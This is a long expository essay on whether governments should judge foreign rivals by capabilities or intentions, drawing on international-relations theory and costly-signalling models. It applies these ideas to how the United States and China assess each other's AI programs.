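# Capabilities versus intentions in how states assess rival AI programs

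## What capabilities and intentions mean, and what makes an AI program hard to read

Governments judge a foreign rival by its capabilities (what it can do) and its perceived intentions (what they think it plans to do). Scholars of international relations disagree about which deserves more weight, which one governments rely on in practice, and whether presidents and intelligence agencies rely on the same one. The choice matters because a government that looks only at weapons may arm against a neighbor that meant no harm and frighten it into arming too, while one that trusts its judgment of a neighbor's plans may learn too late that it was wrong. Most of the evidence on these questions comes from armies, fleets and missiles. The United States and China now face the same choice about each other's AI programs, which are harder to observe than a fleet.

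### Capability, intention and motive

Capability is what a state can do with the forces, technology and resources it has or will soon have. An estimate that leaves out half-built ships, for example, will be wrong within a couple of years. Intention is what a state plans to do, above all whether it plans to change the status quo, meaning the existing division of territory, power and influence. Motive is the reason behind the plan. Two states may both plan to seize the same strait, one because it fears a blockade and the other because it wants to tax other countries' shipping. A guarantee of free passage might satisfy the first state but would not satisfy the second.

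Political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) separates motive from intention in this way and sorts perceived intentions into three categories. An expansionist state is determined to extend its power and influence beyond its borders. An opportunistic state would like the balance of power to shift in its favor and may have plans ready for an opportunity, but it does not seek one out, and it holds back when it expects to lose a lot by acting. A status quo state wants only to keep its relative position.

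Her Cold War examples show what American officials believed about the Soviet Union, which may differ from what was true of it. In early 1978 Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia expel a Somali army. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, concluded that Moscow had "a larger design in mind", an expansionist reading. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw Soviet conduct in Africa as "attempts to exploit targets of opportunity". A clear status quo reading is harder to find, but President Ronald Reagan came close in 1988, when he said after a summit in Moscow that his old phrase "evil empire" belonged to "another time, another era".

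Opportunistic states complicate the distinction between capabilities and intentions because their intentions depend on capabilities. What such a state will do next year depends on how much it stands to lose, which depends partly on how strong the observer is. The observer therefore cannot forecast the state's behavior from what it wants without also considering what it could get away with.

A state's motive can also be a misleading guide to how much it wants. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, Vance judged that Moscow had acted mainly for defensive reasons and had no long-term ambitions in the region beyond Afghanistan. He may have been right, but the second judgment does not follow from the first, because a frightened state can want a great deal of territory. Jervis (1978) observes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a state that acquires a buffer zone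 for its safety tends to want another to protect the first. He quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour complaining that the "gateways of India", which Britain supposedly had to guard, were farther from India every time he discussed them.

### Multiplying the two estimates

A formula common in defense circles joins capability and intention. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 article by the American political scientist J. David Singer. With "intent" standing for intention, it runs:

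perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Capability and hostile intent are multiplied, so if either is zero, the threat is zero. Suppose an observer in Washington scores capability from 0 to 100 and hostile intent from 0 to 1. France, which has nuclear-armed submarines, might score 60 for capability and 0 for intent, and Americans don't worry about French submarines. A militia that hates the United States but cannot reach it scores 0 for capability and 1 for intent. If the scores were added instead, both would count as threats, which is not how anyone treats them.

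Singer was writing about disarmament and, according to Greenhough, concluded that states should hand their weapons to the United Nations, which would reduce the capability term. Greenhough argues that the Cold War threat instead disappeared because the hostile intent ended when the Soviet Union fell. This is a little too simple, since the collapse also weakened the Soviet army. Still, thousands of nuclear warheads stayed in Russia while Western fear of them dropped.

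One formula for perceived threat multiplies a rival's estimated capability by its estimated hostility. Between great powers neither estimate reaches zero, so if a rival doubles its capability, the observer's estimate of its hostility has to halve for perceived threat to stay the same. The formula also treats the two estimates as separate, but observers often derive one from the other. An analyst who takes a bigger arsenal as evidence of worse intentions counts the arsenal twice. If capability doubles and the estimate of hostility doubles in response, perceived threat quadruples. Something like this seems to have happened in the 1980s, when US intelligence agencies overestimated Soviet forces and, in Yarhi-Milo's account, overstated Soviet hostility partly as a result.

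Other theorists use different terms. *Threat Perception in International Relations* (Miguel, 2013) contrasts classical realists, for whom threat grows with the gap in military power, with the political scientist Stephen Walt. Walt argued in 1987 that states also consider how near a rival is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive it seems. Nearness and attacking power are arguably just parts of capability, since they affect what the rival could do to the state assessing it. Aggressiveness is what Singer calls intent.

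The observer estimates both quantities in the formula, so their product measures fear, which can run high even between states that would each prefer to be left alone. In this situation, known as the security dilemma, steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. Jervis illustrates it with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could raid any coast and cut off any country's trade and colonies. When Germany began to build a powerful navy, the British objected that it could only be an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis calls them half right, because the German navy was indeed an anti-British instrument, but the British overlooked that German trade and colonies were already vulnerable to the Royal Navy, whatever Britain intended.

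### Should, do, and correctly

Writers on capabilities and intentions often conflate three questions: how a state should judge its rivals given the information it can get, how states actually judge them, and whether those judgments turn out to be correct. Evidence on one question does very little to answer the others. For example, a president may ignore the best evidence available, and a careful method can give a wrong answer when a lucky guess would have been right.

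Some of the trouble comes from the word "should," which can express either advice or a prediction. Yarhi-Milo introduces the capabilities thesis as the claim that observers "should infer" a rival's intentions from its military power, then tests it against archives as a prediction that they will. That is a fair test of how officials behave, but it can't refute a theorist who meant the thesis as advice. If the documents show a president relying on his personal impression of the other leader, the theorist can reply that the president was being foolish. The same goes for the advice to heed costly signals, the actions that a state with hostile plans would be less willing to take.

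Yarhi-Milo does not judge whether British or American observers were right, because that would require first establishing what the leaders of Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union believed their own intentions to be. Even when a forecast fails, it is difficult to tell what the analysts got wrong. In a later article, *War and Misperception*, Jervis distinguishes mistakes about a state's motives and goals from mistakes about the situation it faces, and either kind can produce a wrong prediction. If analysts expect a rival to stay at peace and it attacks, they may have underrated its ambition, or they may have judged its ambition about right but not known how desperate its position had become. Estimates of capability are easier to check, because inspectors or a victorious army can sometimes go in afterwards and count what is there.

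### The parts of an AI program

Outsiders can see some parts of an AI program far better than others. The chips are specialized processors that carry out the calculations, and data centers are the buildings that house many thousands of them and supply power and cooling. Researchers and engineers use these to produce models, with training methods that exist as code and as know-how in people's heads. Developers release some models, which anyone, including a rival's analysts, can then try, and keep others in-house temporarily or permanently. Models at or near the highest level of general ability at any given time are called frontier models.

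Satellites can find a rival's data centers but not its training methods, and a better method gets more ability out of the same chips. Hardware is still informative. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that for at least a decade the dominant approach to AI has turned ever larger amounts of data and computing power into steadily better performance. A state with few chips is therefore probably not far ahead. But they write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that assessments of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. They expect different governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power.

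Automated AI research makes the counting harder still. This means using AI systems to improve AI systems by writing code, running experiments and proposing new methods. If the improved system is also better at this work, each improvement can help produce the next. In the extreme case, which Rendall and his co-authors discuss as an "intelligence explosion", this feedback could lead quickly to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work. They think the early stages of this feedback are arguably visible already in the large role that AI coding agents play in AI engineering. They also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change much in the world.

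Even the slow version of automated AI research makes a rival hard to assess. An estimate of capability should cover what a state will soon have, which for warships means the ships under construction. If a laboratory's AI systems are speeding up its own research, an observer needs to know how good those systems are and how much they help, and neither is visible from outside. The number of researchers the laboratory employs is no longer a reliable measure of how much research it does.

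Intentions are no easier to infer from an AI program. The same frontier model can write and check software, digest documents or plan a long task for a bank, a biology laboratory or a military staff. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) calls AI "the quintessential dual-use technology", meaning it serves both civilian and military purposes. Cybersecurity is the clearest example: a system that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. Britain's fleet was also dual-use to some degree, since it protected merchant ships and threatened coasts, but battleships had no commercial customers. A new AI data center may have both a good commercial explanation and a military use.

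An AI company and its government can have different intentions for the same model. In the United States, private companies build the leading models, and the government buys access or can choose to pressure the companies. A company may plan to sell a model as a coding assistant while a ministry plans to use it for cyberattacks. "A state's AI program" therefore means everything the state could draw on, and the intention that matters to a foreign rival is the government's, including plans it has not made yet.

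Arguments about how states will read each other's AI programs rest mainly on two premises. The first is that capability may be hidden, because a state's strongest models may be unreleased and its best methods secret. The second is that stated intentions may be impossible to check. A government can announce that it wants AI only for growth and defense, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists technical problems that remain to be solved before countries could show each other that their AI systems comply with agreed properties. Even a sincere promise is hard to word. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers promises not to threaten other states with AI and raises the question of which strikes against weapons on an adversary's territory would still count as "defensive".

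How far each of the two premises holds is an empirical question. Singer's formula gives a rough idea of what is at stake if both hold. Suppose an observer can place a rival's AI capability only between 20 and 80, and its hostile intent only between 0.1 and 0.5. Perceived threat then ranges from 2 to 40. Fixing capability at 50 through better information would narrow that range to between 5 and 25, which is still a fivefold difference, due entirely to uncertainty about intention.

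## The case for judging rivals by what they can do

If most of the uncertainty about a threat comes from the rival's intentions, a government could stop estimating them and set hostile intent at 1 in Singer's formula, leaving only capability to estimate. Several groups recommend something like this, for different and partly conflicting reasons. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, holds that nobody can know another state's intentions. Some scholars hold nearly the opposite, that analysts can infer what a state wants from its weapons. Military intelligence officers have long taught that analysts should report what an enemy can do without trying to judge what it plans to do.

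### Watching power because intentions are unknowable

In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, Mearsheimer bases his theory, offensive realism, on five assumptions: no authority stands above states, all states have some ability to attack others, they can never be certain of one another's intentions, they rank survival above their other goals, and they are reasonably good at choosing strategies that keep them alive. A state in this position has no higher authority to turn to if a neighbor attacks, so it is safest when it is much stronger than every neighbor. Each great power therefore competes for power and watches how much its rivals have.

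Mearsheimer's theory depends most on its assumption about intentions. Kenneth Waltz, an earlier theorist of the same school, thought that the lack of a higher authority and the wish to survive were enough to make states compete. Mearsheimer disagreed in an interview, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006). He argued that states that want only to survive have no reason to fear each other unless some of them might want more. Proof that states can communicate their intentions, he said, would deal his theory "a mortal blow".

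Mearsheimer (2010) argues in *The Gathering Storm* that states can't be certain of their rivals' intentions. Observers can see and count military forces, but intentions are in the minds of decision makers, who sometimes lie about them. Experts still disagree about whether the Soviet Union wanted to dominate Eurasia. Even a correct reading of intentions goes out of date, because nobody knows who will run a country's foreign policy in ten years.

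He adds that good behavior by a weak state is poor evidence. In 2010 he wrote that China had not been meaningfully aggressive toward its neighbors, but that it was too weak to start a fight with the United States. Later events give this some support. One of the letters in Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), an exchange about China's aims, argues that even if those aims never changed, Beijing has become more active and more willing to take risks as its capabilities have grown. If that is right, an analyst who had tracked Chinese shipbuilding since 2010 would have forecast China's behavior better than one who understood its goals perfectly but ignored its ships.

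Mearsheimer offers this argument as both description and advice. He writes that China's neighbors already focus mainly on its capabilities, and Karkour (2026), in *Public intellectual and the prison of theory*, points out that Mearsheimer's best-known book also sets out to explain how states "should behave". Either way, the argument needs capabilities to be "reasonably easy to measure", as Mearsheimer puts it, and tanks meet that condition better than unreleased AI models do.

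### Arms as evidence of intent

Scholars who accept the capabilities thesis still estimate a rival's intentions, but they infer them from its forces. A state planning an attack would be unlikely to scrap a large part of its forces, because that would reduce its ability to attack. By the same reasoning, a sudden buildup suggests hostile intentions.

Charles Glaser, a political scientist who has written about the security dilemma since the 1990s, complains that analysts of military strategy often overlook its political consequences, meaning how it changes what an adversary wants and what the adversary believes about the state it faces. A buildup makes a state stronger, but it can also persuade a rival that the state is greedy, Glaser's word for one that wants more than security. The rival may then arm in response, even if it is wrong about the state's aims.

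How much a buildup reveals about a rival's motives depends on how likely a peaceful but frightened state would be to do the same. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a rival is greedy, and that a greedy state would build up its forces 90% of the time. If a frightened state would do so 60% of the time, seeing the buildup should raise the observer's estimate from 30% to only 39%. If a frightened state would do so just 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 79%. If both kinds of state are equally likely to arm, the buildup reveals nothing about the rival's motives.

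Mearsheimer thinks the real world is close to that last case, because most weapons can be used for both defense and attack. Delegates to the 1932 Disarmament Conference tried and failed to classify tanks and aircraft carriers as offensive or defensive. Chinese naval leaders call their strategy "Far Sea Defense" and understandably want to protect their country's shipping, but none of China's neighbors is likely to see a large Chinese fleet as defensive. U.S. forces look no more defensive to China. The United States accounted for 43% of the world's military spending in 2009, and in 1996 it sent aircraft carriers to the waters around Taiwan. Mearsheimer concludes that anyone who inferred intentions from military forces would judge both countries to be aggressors.

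He and the defenders of the capabilities thesis both watch arsenals, but for different reasons. If he is right that arms reveal little about motives, a government may have good reason to worry about a rival's buildup but would be mistaken to treat it as proof of hostility.

Glaser's later work suggests a way to narrow the disagreement. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, he asks whether a buildup is the best way for a state to protect itself in its situation. If it is, a peaceful state would arm too, so the buildup reveals little about motives. When a state arms well beyond what its situation calls for, its rivals have better grounds for suspicion. But they still have to judge how the other government sees its situation, which is not much easier than judging its motives.

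### The rule in military intelligence

Soldiers came to a similar preference through the problems of the battlefield. A French colonel, Bernis, gave an early and unusually full statement of it in a 1934 book on field intelligence. He contrasted two methods. An officer using the method of intentions, which Bernis associated with the German army, decides which maneuver the enemy has in mind and plans for that one. An officer using the method of capabilities sorts everything the enemy could do into a few hypotheses. Together, these hypotheses must cover every move that could upset the commander's plan, and all the moves within one hypothesis must affect the plan in the same way.

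One of Bernis's examples is the battle of Guise in August 1914. The German general Karl von Bülow was chasing a retreating French army, and he changed his plans four times in 24 hours, each time assuming the French would keep retreating. The French commander, Charles Lanrezac, had three plans in a similar period, the last two under orders to counterattack. The Germans were completely surprised when the French turned and fought. A spy who had correctly reported Lanrezac's first plan would have misled them. In another of Bernis's examples, from 1870, the Germans acted on the assumption that the French marshal Bazaine meant to retreat to Verdun, but historians are still unsure whether he had any intention at all.

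The idea soon appeared in the United States. Major Edwin Schwien graduated from the French war college, then taught at the US Army's staff school at Fort Leavenworth and published *Combat Intelligence* in 1936. According to the Army historian Bigelow, Schwien thought it was dangerous to try to determine enemy intentions because the signs can mislead, and he drew most of his examples from French experience in the First World War. His training and examples suggest that American officers learned the rule at least partly from the French.

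When the CIA was set up after the Second World War, it borrowed heavily from military doctrine, including a rule that, in its strict version, forbids an intelligence officer to leave out any important enemy capability, however improbable. Smith explains in *Notes on 'Capabilities' in National Intelligence* why this rule caused trouble. A commander in the field can follow it because the opposing army has only so many options, but a whole country has far too many to list. Britain could have conquered Iceland, for example, and this would have affected American security, but no analyst would have warned a president about it, because Britain had no reason to do it.

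An analyst who drops Iceland from the list has made a judgment about British intentions. Smith accepts this and sets limits on such judgments. Analysts may leave out a course of action if it would serve none of the country's goals, if the country's politics or morals stand in the way, or if it would require too great a sacrifice. But they should reject such courses as improbable, never as impossible, because few people had expected Tito, Yugoslavia's communist leader, to turn against Stalin. They should also give policymakers a few alternatives instead of a single prediction.

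Smith also separates gross capability, what a state could do if nobody resisted, from net capability, what it could do against the opposition it would meet. The military's lists gave gross capability. Analysts could hardly calculate net capability for a Soviet attack on Western Europe, because that required American war plans, which intelligence agencies did not have. Smith thought this reduced the value of the estimates. A reader who mistook a list of gross capabilities for a forecast would also overestimate the Soviet threat to NATO.

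The Army's doctrine was less strict than the slogan. According to the CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates*, a reply to Smith and another writer, the doctrine told intelligence officers to judge how likely the enemy was to adopt each capability when they had enough information to do so.

Cynthia Grabo, who spent decades in US intelligence working to warn of attacks, criticized the rule more directly in her book *Anticipating Surprise*. She agreed that a field commander who plans around a guess about the enemy's intentions risks disaster. But she thought the rule a poor guide for national intelligence, because presidents and legislators expect to hear what a rival is going to do. When they complain of an intelligence failure, they almost always mean that nobody told them an attack was coming, and rarely that analysts miscounted the enemy's divisions. The Soviet army was able to attack West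 Germany on any day for about forty years, so a daily report that it could do so would have been accurate but useless as a warning.

Judging rivals by what they can do is good advice for a colonel who has to defend a position tonight and can prepare for most of what the enemy might try. A government planning ten years of spending can't prepare for everything, so it needs some view of what its rivals want in order to choose which dangers to neglect.

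### Rosato's intentions pessimism

Mearsheimer mostly asserts that intentions are unknowable. Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, has done the most to argue for this claim, in a 2014/15 article, "The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers", and a book, *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021). He argues that great powers can rarely if ever be confident that their peers have benign intentions, a position he calls intentions pessimism. By intentions he means plans to threaten or use force over the medium to long term.

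Rosato's summary of his argument, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (Belfer Center, 2015), begins with the obstacles to knowing a rival's intentions directly. A handful of people know a great power's plans for using force against major rivals. They want to keep those plans secret, face little pressure to reveal them, and can lie if asked. He thinks this is as true of open democracies as of dictatorships.

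Rosato also doubts that an observer can infer a rival's intentions from the kind of state it is. A state's goals are hard to identify, and knowing them would not reveal its intentions, since a state that only wants security may plan to get it by destroying its rivals. He argues that shared ideology has not kept the peace, and counts Germany in the First World War as a liberal power that fought four others, though many historians would dispute that label. Nor can observers rely on peaceful voters to restrain democratic leaders, who can use their authority and access to secret information to get the policy they want.

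Rosato finds a problem with each kind of behavior that states might use to judge a rival's intentions. Deep cuts in arms would be informative, but they leave a state exposed, so great powers hardly ever make them. Buying only defensive weapons is impractical for a state with several missions, even if others could tell which weapons were defensive. Joining the League of Nations or the United Nations proved little, because members who broke the rules escaped punishment. Past conduct is a good guide only while the same leader pursues the same goals in the same circumstances. States also have reasons to mislead, since an aggressor may act friendly to lull its victims and a peaceful state may act fierce to deter attack.

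Rosato thinks these difficulties are small compared with the problem of predicting future intentions. Even a state that knew a rival's current plans perfectly would know little about what the rival would plan after a change of leader, a new technology or a shift in alliances.

Rosato's claim is about confidence in peaceful intentions, so it is compatible with a recent case that seems to count against the first step. In February 2022 President Joe Biden said he was "convinced" that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade Ukraine, and War on the Rocks (2022) observed that American and British spies appeared to have read the intentions of an isolated autocrat who relied on a few advisers. They found a plan to attack, which a single intercepted order can prove, but no number of intercepts can prove that a state has no such plan.

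Still, failing to find a plan is some evidence that there isn't one. Suppose a government starts with a 30% suspicion that a rival has a plan to attack, and that its spies would find such a plan 60% of the time. If they look and find nothing, the suspicion should fall to about 15%. The government still can't be confident that there is no plan, and it has learned nothing about next year's plans, but it knows a good deal more than it did before the search.

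For his book, Rosato examined five cases in which great powers are supposed to have trusted each other. One was the "great rapprochement" between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906, when Britain stopped competing with the Americans for security. Irfan (2023) reports in *Sebastian Rosato, Intentions in Great Power Politics* that Rosato found the British remained uncertain about American intentions throughout. They stopped competing because they lacked the means to be strong everywhere at once, they had other adversaries, and the United States was far away.

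This is good evidence that two great powers can stop competing without trusting each other, but weaker evidence that uncertainty leads to conflict. If the British had assumed the worst, they would have worried a great deal about Canada, which was part of their empire and shared a long border with the United States. They remained uncertain but acted as though an American attack was not worth preparing for.

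Irfan has a different doubt, about the last of the five cases, the end of the Cold War. Rosato explains that the Soviet Union also gave up for lack of resources. Irfan replies that a state too weak to compete with its main rival may no longer be a great power, in which case a theory about great powers would hardly apply to it.

In *Correspondence* (2015), Glaser, Andrew Kydd, Mark Haas and John Owen debated Rosato's 2014/15 article with him in the journal that had published it. Each of the four critics had earlier defended a kind of inference that Rosato rejects. Glaser and Kydd had argued that states can learn from costly military restraint, while Haas had stressed shared ideology and Owen liberal democracy. In his book six years later, Rosato still maintained that optimistic claims about reading benign intentions are wrong.

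Much of this disagreement is about how much information is enough. Rosato asks whether any evidence can make a great power confident of a rival's intentions, and he is probably right that none can. But evidence can be useful without producing confidence. Glaser (2024) writes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice is to deter a greedy rival, while a government facing an insecure one has to consider the security dilemma, because its own arms may be part of what the rival fears. A government following that advice might sensibly change its policy if its estimate of the chance that its rival was greedy fell from 60% to 30%, even though it would have been uncertain by Rosato's standard the whole time.

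### Assuming the worst or buying insurance

Even if Rosato is right that no great power can be confident that a peer means well, it doesn't follow that a great power should assume the peer means harm. It can take limited precautions, as people do when they insure their houses against fire but don't move out.

A made-up example shows the difference. A government can build no new forces, a modest program or a large one. Each option has a price and limits the damage if the rival attacks. The last two columns add the price to the expected damage, first for a 10% chance of attack and then for a government that treats attack as certain.

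| Program | Price | Damage if attacked | Total at a 10% chance | Total if attack is certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 10 | 100 |
| Modest | 3 | 40 | 7 | 43 |
| Large | 12 | 10 | 13 | 22 |

A government that assumes the worst buys the large program. One that puts the chance at 10% buys the modest program, which is the right choice for any chance between 5% and 30%. A government therefore needs only a rough estimate of the chance to choose well, and Rosato does not show that governments cannot make one.

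Mearsheimer's best defense is that the stakes are higher than the table assumes. A conquered state may not get another chance, and it has nobody to call for help. If the damage figures were ten times larger, the large program would be the best choice whenever the chance of attack exceeded 3%. Assuming the worst would then be nearly the right policy, even toward a rival that is probably peaceful. But this conclusion depends on the size of the possible loss. If a state could survive defeat, or if extra arms were very expensive, the same uncertainty about intentions would justify much less arming.

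Mearsheimer himself makes this kind of trade-off. In *Conversations in International Relations*, his interviewers asked why, if nobody can know the future, the United States was not justified in attacking Iraq before it could build nuclear weapons that might reach terrorists. He answered that he would gladly take away every other country's nuclear weapons if it were easy, but that he had expected the war to be a disaster and had preferred containment, even if that meant living with an Iraqi bomb. He also thought Iraq was highly unlikely to give a weapon to al-Qaeda, because it would lose control of it and risk American retaliation. Although he based this forecast of a rival's choices on Iraq's incentives and not on trust in Saddam Hussein, a government that assumed the worst could not have made it.

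The case for restraint gets stronger when both sides reason the same way. If both governments in the original table buy the large program, and each one's new forces cancel much of the other's protection, the damage from an attack goes back up to 40. At a 10% chance of attack, each then bears a total of 16, compared with 7 if both had bought the modest program. If the buildup frightens them enough to raise the chance of war to 30%, the total rises to 24. Neither will stop alone if it believes that an attack is certain and that falling behind would bring even greater damage.

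Mearsheimer concedes that states which compete for power "sometimes miss opportunities for peace", but thinks they have no choice if they hope to survive. RAND's *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022) disputes his view that an aggressive, militarized form of Chinese ambition is unavoidable, and warns that this belief could make the rivalry more dangerous if it shaped American policy. In his Belfer Center summary, Rosato calls intense competition between the two countries tragic and "virtually inevitable" if China's rise continues. It would be close to inevitable if great powers always responded to uncertainty by building up as many arms as they could afford, but in his own British case a great power did not.

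Whether two governments can settle for the modest program depends on whether either can lower the other's estimate. Mearsheimer pressed his interviewers on how a state could do that. They cited Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, who cut the forces his country would have needed for a surprise attack. Mearsheimer replied that the collapse of Soviet power was what reassured the West.

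## The case for inferring intentions from costly actions

A government that wants to look less threatening has to do something that a hostile government would be less likely to do. Announcing peaceful aims doesn't qualify, because a state planning an invasion has at least as much reason to announce them. Scholars call such statements cheap talk because a state loses nothing by making them, whether they are true or false. Many actions are just as uninformative. If a state can break a friendship treaty without consequence, its neighbor learns nothing from its signature, because a benign state would sign intending to keep the treaty and a hostile one would sign to make its neighbor relax.

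According to the behavior thesis, observers infer intentions from costly actions other than arming, such as interventions, withdrawals and treaties. Its supporters agree with Mearsheimer that states lie, but they think some lies hurt a state more than they help it, so observers can sometimes believe what its actions imply.

### The price of a believable signal

Suppose a benign state would gain 10 from its neighbor's trust, because it could trade freely and spend less on its army, while a hostile state would gain only 4. Either would lose 6 by pulling its tanks back from the border. Withdrawing would leave the benign state 4 better off and the hostile state 2 worse off, so only the benign state withdraws, and a neighbor that sees the tanks leave knows the state is benign. If the loss were 3, both would withdraw, and if it were 12, neither would. Withdrawal distinguishes the two only if the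 loss is smaller than what a benign state gains from trust and larger than what a hostile state gains.

These numbers favor the theory. A hostile state may well gain more from being trusted than a benign one does, because an unsuspecting neighbor is easy to conquer. If the hostile state gained 15, no action that cost both kinds of state the same amount could distinguish them. But the same action often costs them different amounts. A benign state that pulls back its tanks gives up some safety, while a hostile state also gives up the surprise attack it was planning. If withdrawal costs the hostile state 20 and the benign state 6, it distinguishes them even when the hostile state would gain 15 from being trusted. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) states the general requirement that a signal must be costly to a dishonest sender but need not cost an honest one anything.

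Few actions separate states perfectly. A frightened benign state may leave its tanks where they are, and a patient hostile one may withdraw them and come back in five years. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observer should change its mind:

P(hostile | action) = P(hostile) × P(action | hostile) ÷ [P(hostile) × P(action | hostile) + P(benign) × P(action | benign)]

P(hostile) is the prior, the probability the observer assigned to hostility before seeing the action. P(action | hostile) is the share of hostile states that would take the action. The left side is the posterior, the probability the observer assigns to hostility after seeing it.

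Suppose a rival is equally likely to be benign or hostile, and that 80% of benign states and 20% of hostile states would take the action. Of 100 such rivals, 40 benign ones and 10 hostile ones would act, so a rival that acts has a 20% chance (10 in 50) of being hostile. If both kinds take the action at the same rate, the chance stays at 50%. At a rate of 60%, for example, 30 benign and 30 hostile rivals would act.

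However large its cost, an action is informative about a state's intentions only if that cost deters hostile states more than benign ones. The Soviet Union lost more than 20 million people in its war with Germany, but its allies could learn little from this about its plans for Eastern Europe, because a country under invasion will fight regardless of what it wants afterwards.

A rival's failure to make the gesture is also evidence about its intentions. If 80% of 50 benign rivals and 20% of 50 hostile ones make it, 10 benign rivals and 40 hostile ones don't, so a rival that doesn't has an 80% chance of being hostile. A benign government that finds the gesture too risky will therefore look more hostile than it did before.

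### Finding the right stakes

Rosato can accept all of this arithmetic. He already thinks that deep arms cuts are too dangerous for most great powers, and that when a state is safe enough to make them, the sacrifice is small enough that a hostile government could make them too.

Andrew Kydd answers that states can start with a smaller issue. In his 2005 model, two states deal with each other twice, first over a minor issue and then over a major one. He proved that however little they trust each other, the first issue can be sized so that a benign state will risk cooperating and a hostile state won't.

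Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned the model into a laboratory game played for money. In the second round, a benign player earns $1 if both players cooperate and 67 cents for defecting against a partner who cooperates. For a hostile player, these two amounts are swapped. Either kind of player earns 33 cents if both defect and nothing for cooperating while the other defects. The first round has the same payoffs, multiplied by a factor that sets the stakes.

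Suppose each player sees a one-in-three chance that the other is benign, and the two rounds have equal stakes. Being trusted in the second round is worth an average of 22 cents to either kind of player. If benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones defect, cooperating costs a benign player 11 cents on average, because the partner will probably defect. It costs a hostile player 33 cents, because it also means giving up the chance to exploit a cooperative partner. So only the benign player gains by cooperating. If the first-round stakes are a fifth as large, the costs fall to about 2 and 7 cents, and a hostile player gains by faking cooperation. If they are twice as large, the benign player's cost rises to 22 cents, which cancels the gain from being trusted.

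Kydd's result is less comforting when trust is very low. With the same payoffs and a one-in-ten chance that the other player is benign, the first issue has to be worth between 20% and 25% as much as the second. Two governments could hardly measure each other's interests precisely enough to hit such a narrow range. Kydd is right that the range always exists, but Rosato could fairly reply that distrustful states would usually miss it.

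### Four ways to pay

Much of the theory of costly signals grew out of the study of threats. A state that threatens war may be willing to fight, or it may be bluffing. In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways to make such a threat believable, sinking costs and tying hands. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds installment costs and reducible costs by asking when the state incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the state does next.

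A state sinks costs when it pays at once and cannot recover the money whatever happens, as when it builds a nuclear base in an allied country. A state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer later if it backs down, but not if it keeps its word. Fearon's example is President Bill Clinton's mobilization against Haiti in 1994, which was so large and so public that calling it off would have hurt him politically. Scholars call the punishment that voters or allies inflict on a leader who backs down "audience costs".

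A state pays installment costs later, whether or not it carries out its threat. The United States has kept nuclear weapons in Western Europe since the Cold War, although its long-range weapons could reach the same targets. Quek estimates that guarding and maintaining them costs about $260 million a year for a base with 20 warheads. A government can often stop paying, which weakens the signal.

Reducible costs are ones that a state takes on now and partly recovers if it follows through. When President John F. Kennedy announced the blockade of Cuba in October 1962, he evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. The evacuation would have saved lives in a war but would otherwise have been wasted effort, so it made more sense for a president who was prepared to fight. A few days later, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare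 for casualties. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, received this report just before he wrote to propose a settlement. He had also learned that US forces had gone to a higher state of alert, so it is hard to say how much the hospital report influenced him.

Most real signals combine several of these mechanisms. The blockade cost money from the first day and put Kennedy's reputation at risk, and he warned Americans to expect months of sacrifice. Fearon thought pure examples of sunk-cost signals were rare.

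### Why reassurance is harder than threat

Yoder argues that it is systematically harder for a state to reassure a rival by looking less dangerous than to threaten it by looking more dangerous, although the logic of signaling is the same for both.

A resolved government has better ways to signal its intentions than a benign one does. It loses nothing by staking its reputation on a threat, because it means to carry the threat out and will never have to back down. If it buys weapons to show resolve, it can use them in the war. If a benign government cuts its army, passes up territory it could easily take, or signs an arms treaty that favors its rival, it becomes more vulnerable to that rival and to third countries. It can promise restraint in public, but voters who would punish a leader for backing down from a threat may not punish one for breaking a promise to an adversary. Yoder cites experiments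 in which these audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent.

A shift in power makes reassurance harder still, because a hostile state that is growing stronger has good reason to behave well until it is strong enough to stop. If 95% of benign rising states and 90% of hostile ones would behave well, seeing good behavior should lower the estimated chance that a state is hostile only from 50% to 49%. This quantifies Mearsheimer's warning about the good conduct of weak states, and Yoder thinks it helps explain why Americans found China so hard to read in the early 2000s. A rising state's threats are easier to believe, since a state that is willing to fight today will probably be more willing in ten years.

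Observers may also misjudge what an action is about. In the 1930s Nazi Germany presented its expansion as the reunification of ethnic Germans, an aim that other powers could regard as limited. The United States quarreled with Britain through much of the nineteenth century, and a British analyst could have made the opposite mistake of seeing general hostility. The disputes were mainly over the Western Hemisphere, and once they had gone America's way the two countries had little left to fight about. States that make threats have less reason to hide what they care about. In the 1960s Washington admitted that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its promise to stand firm over Berlin easier to believe.

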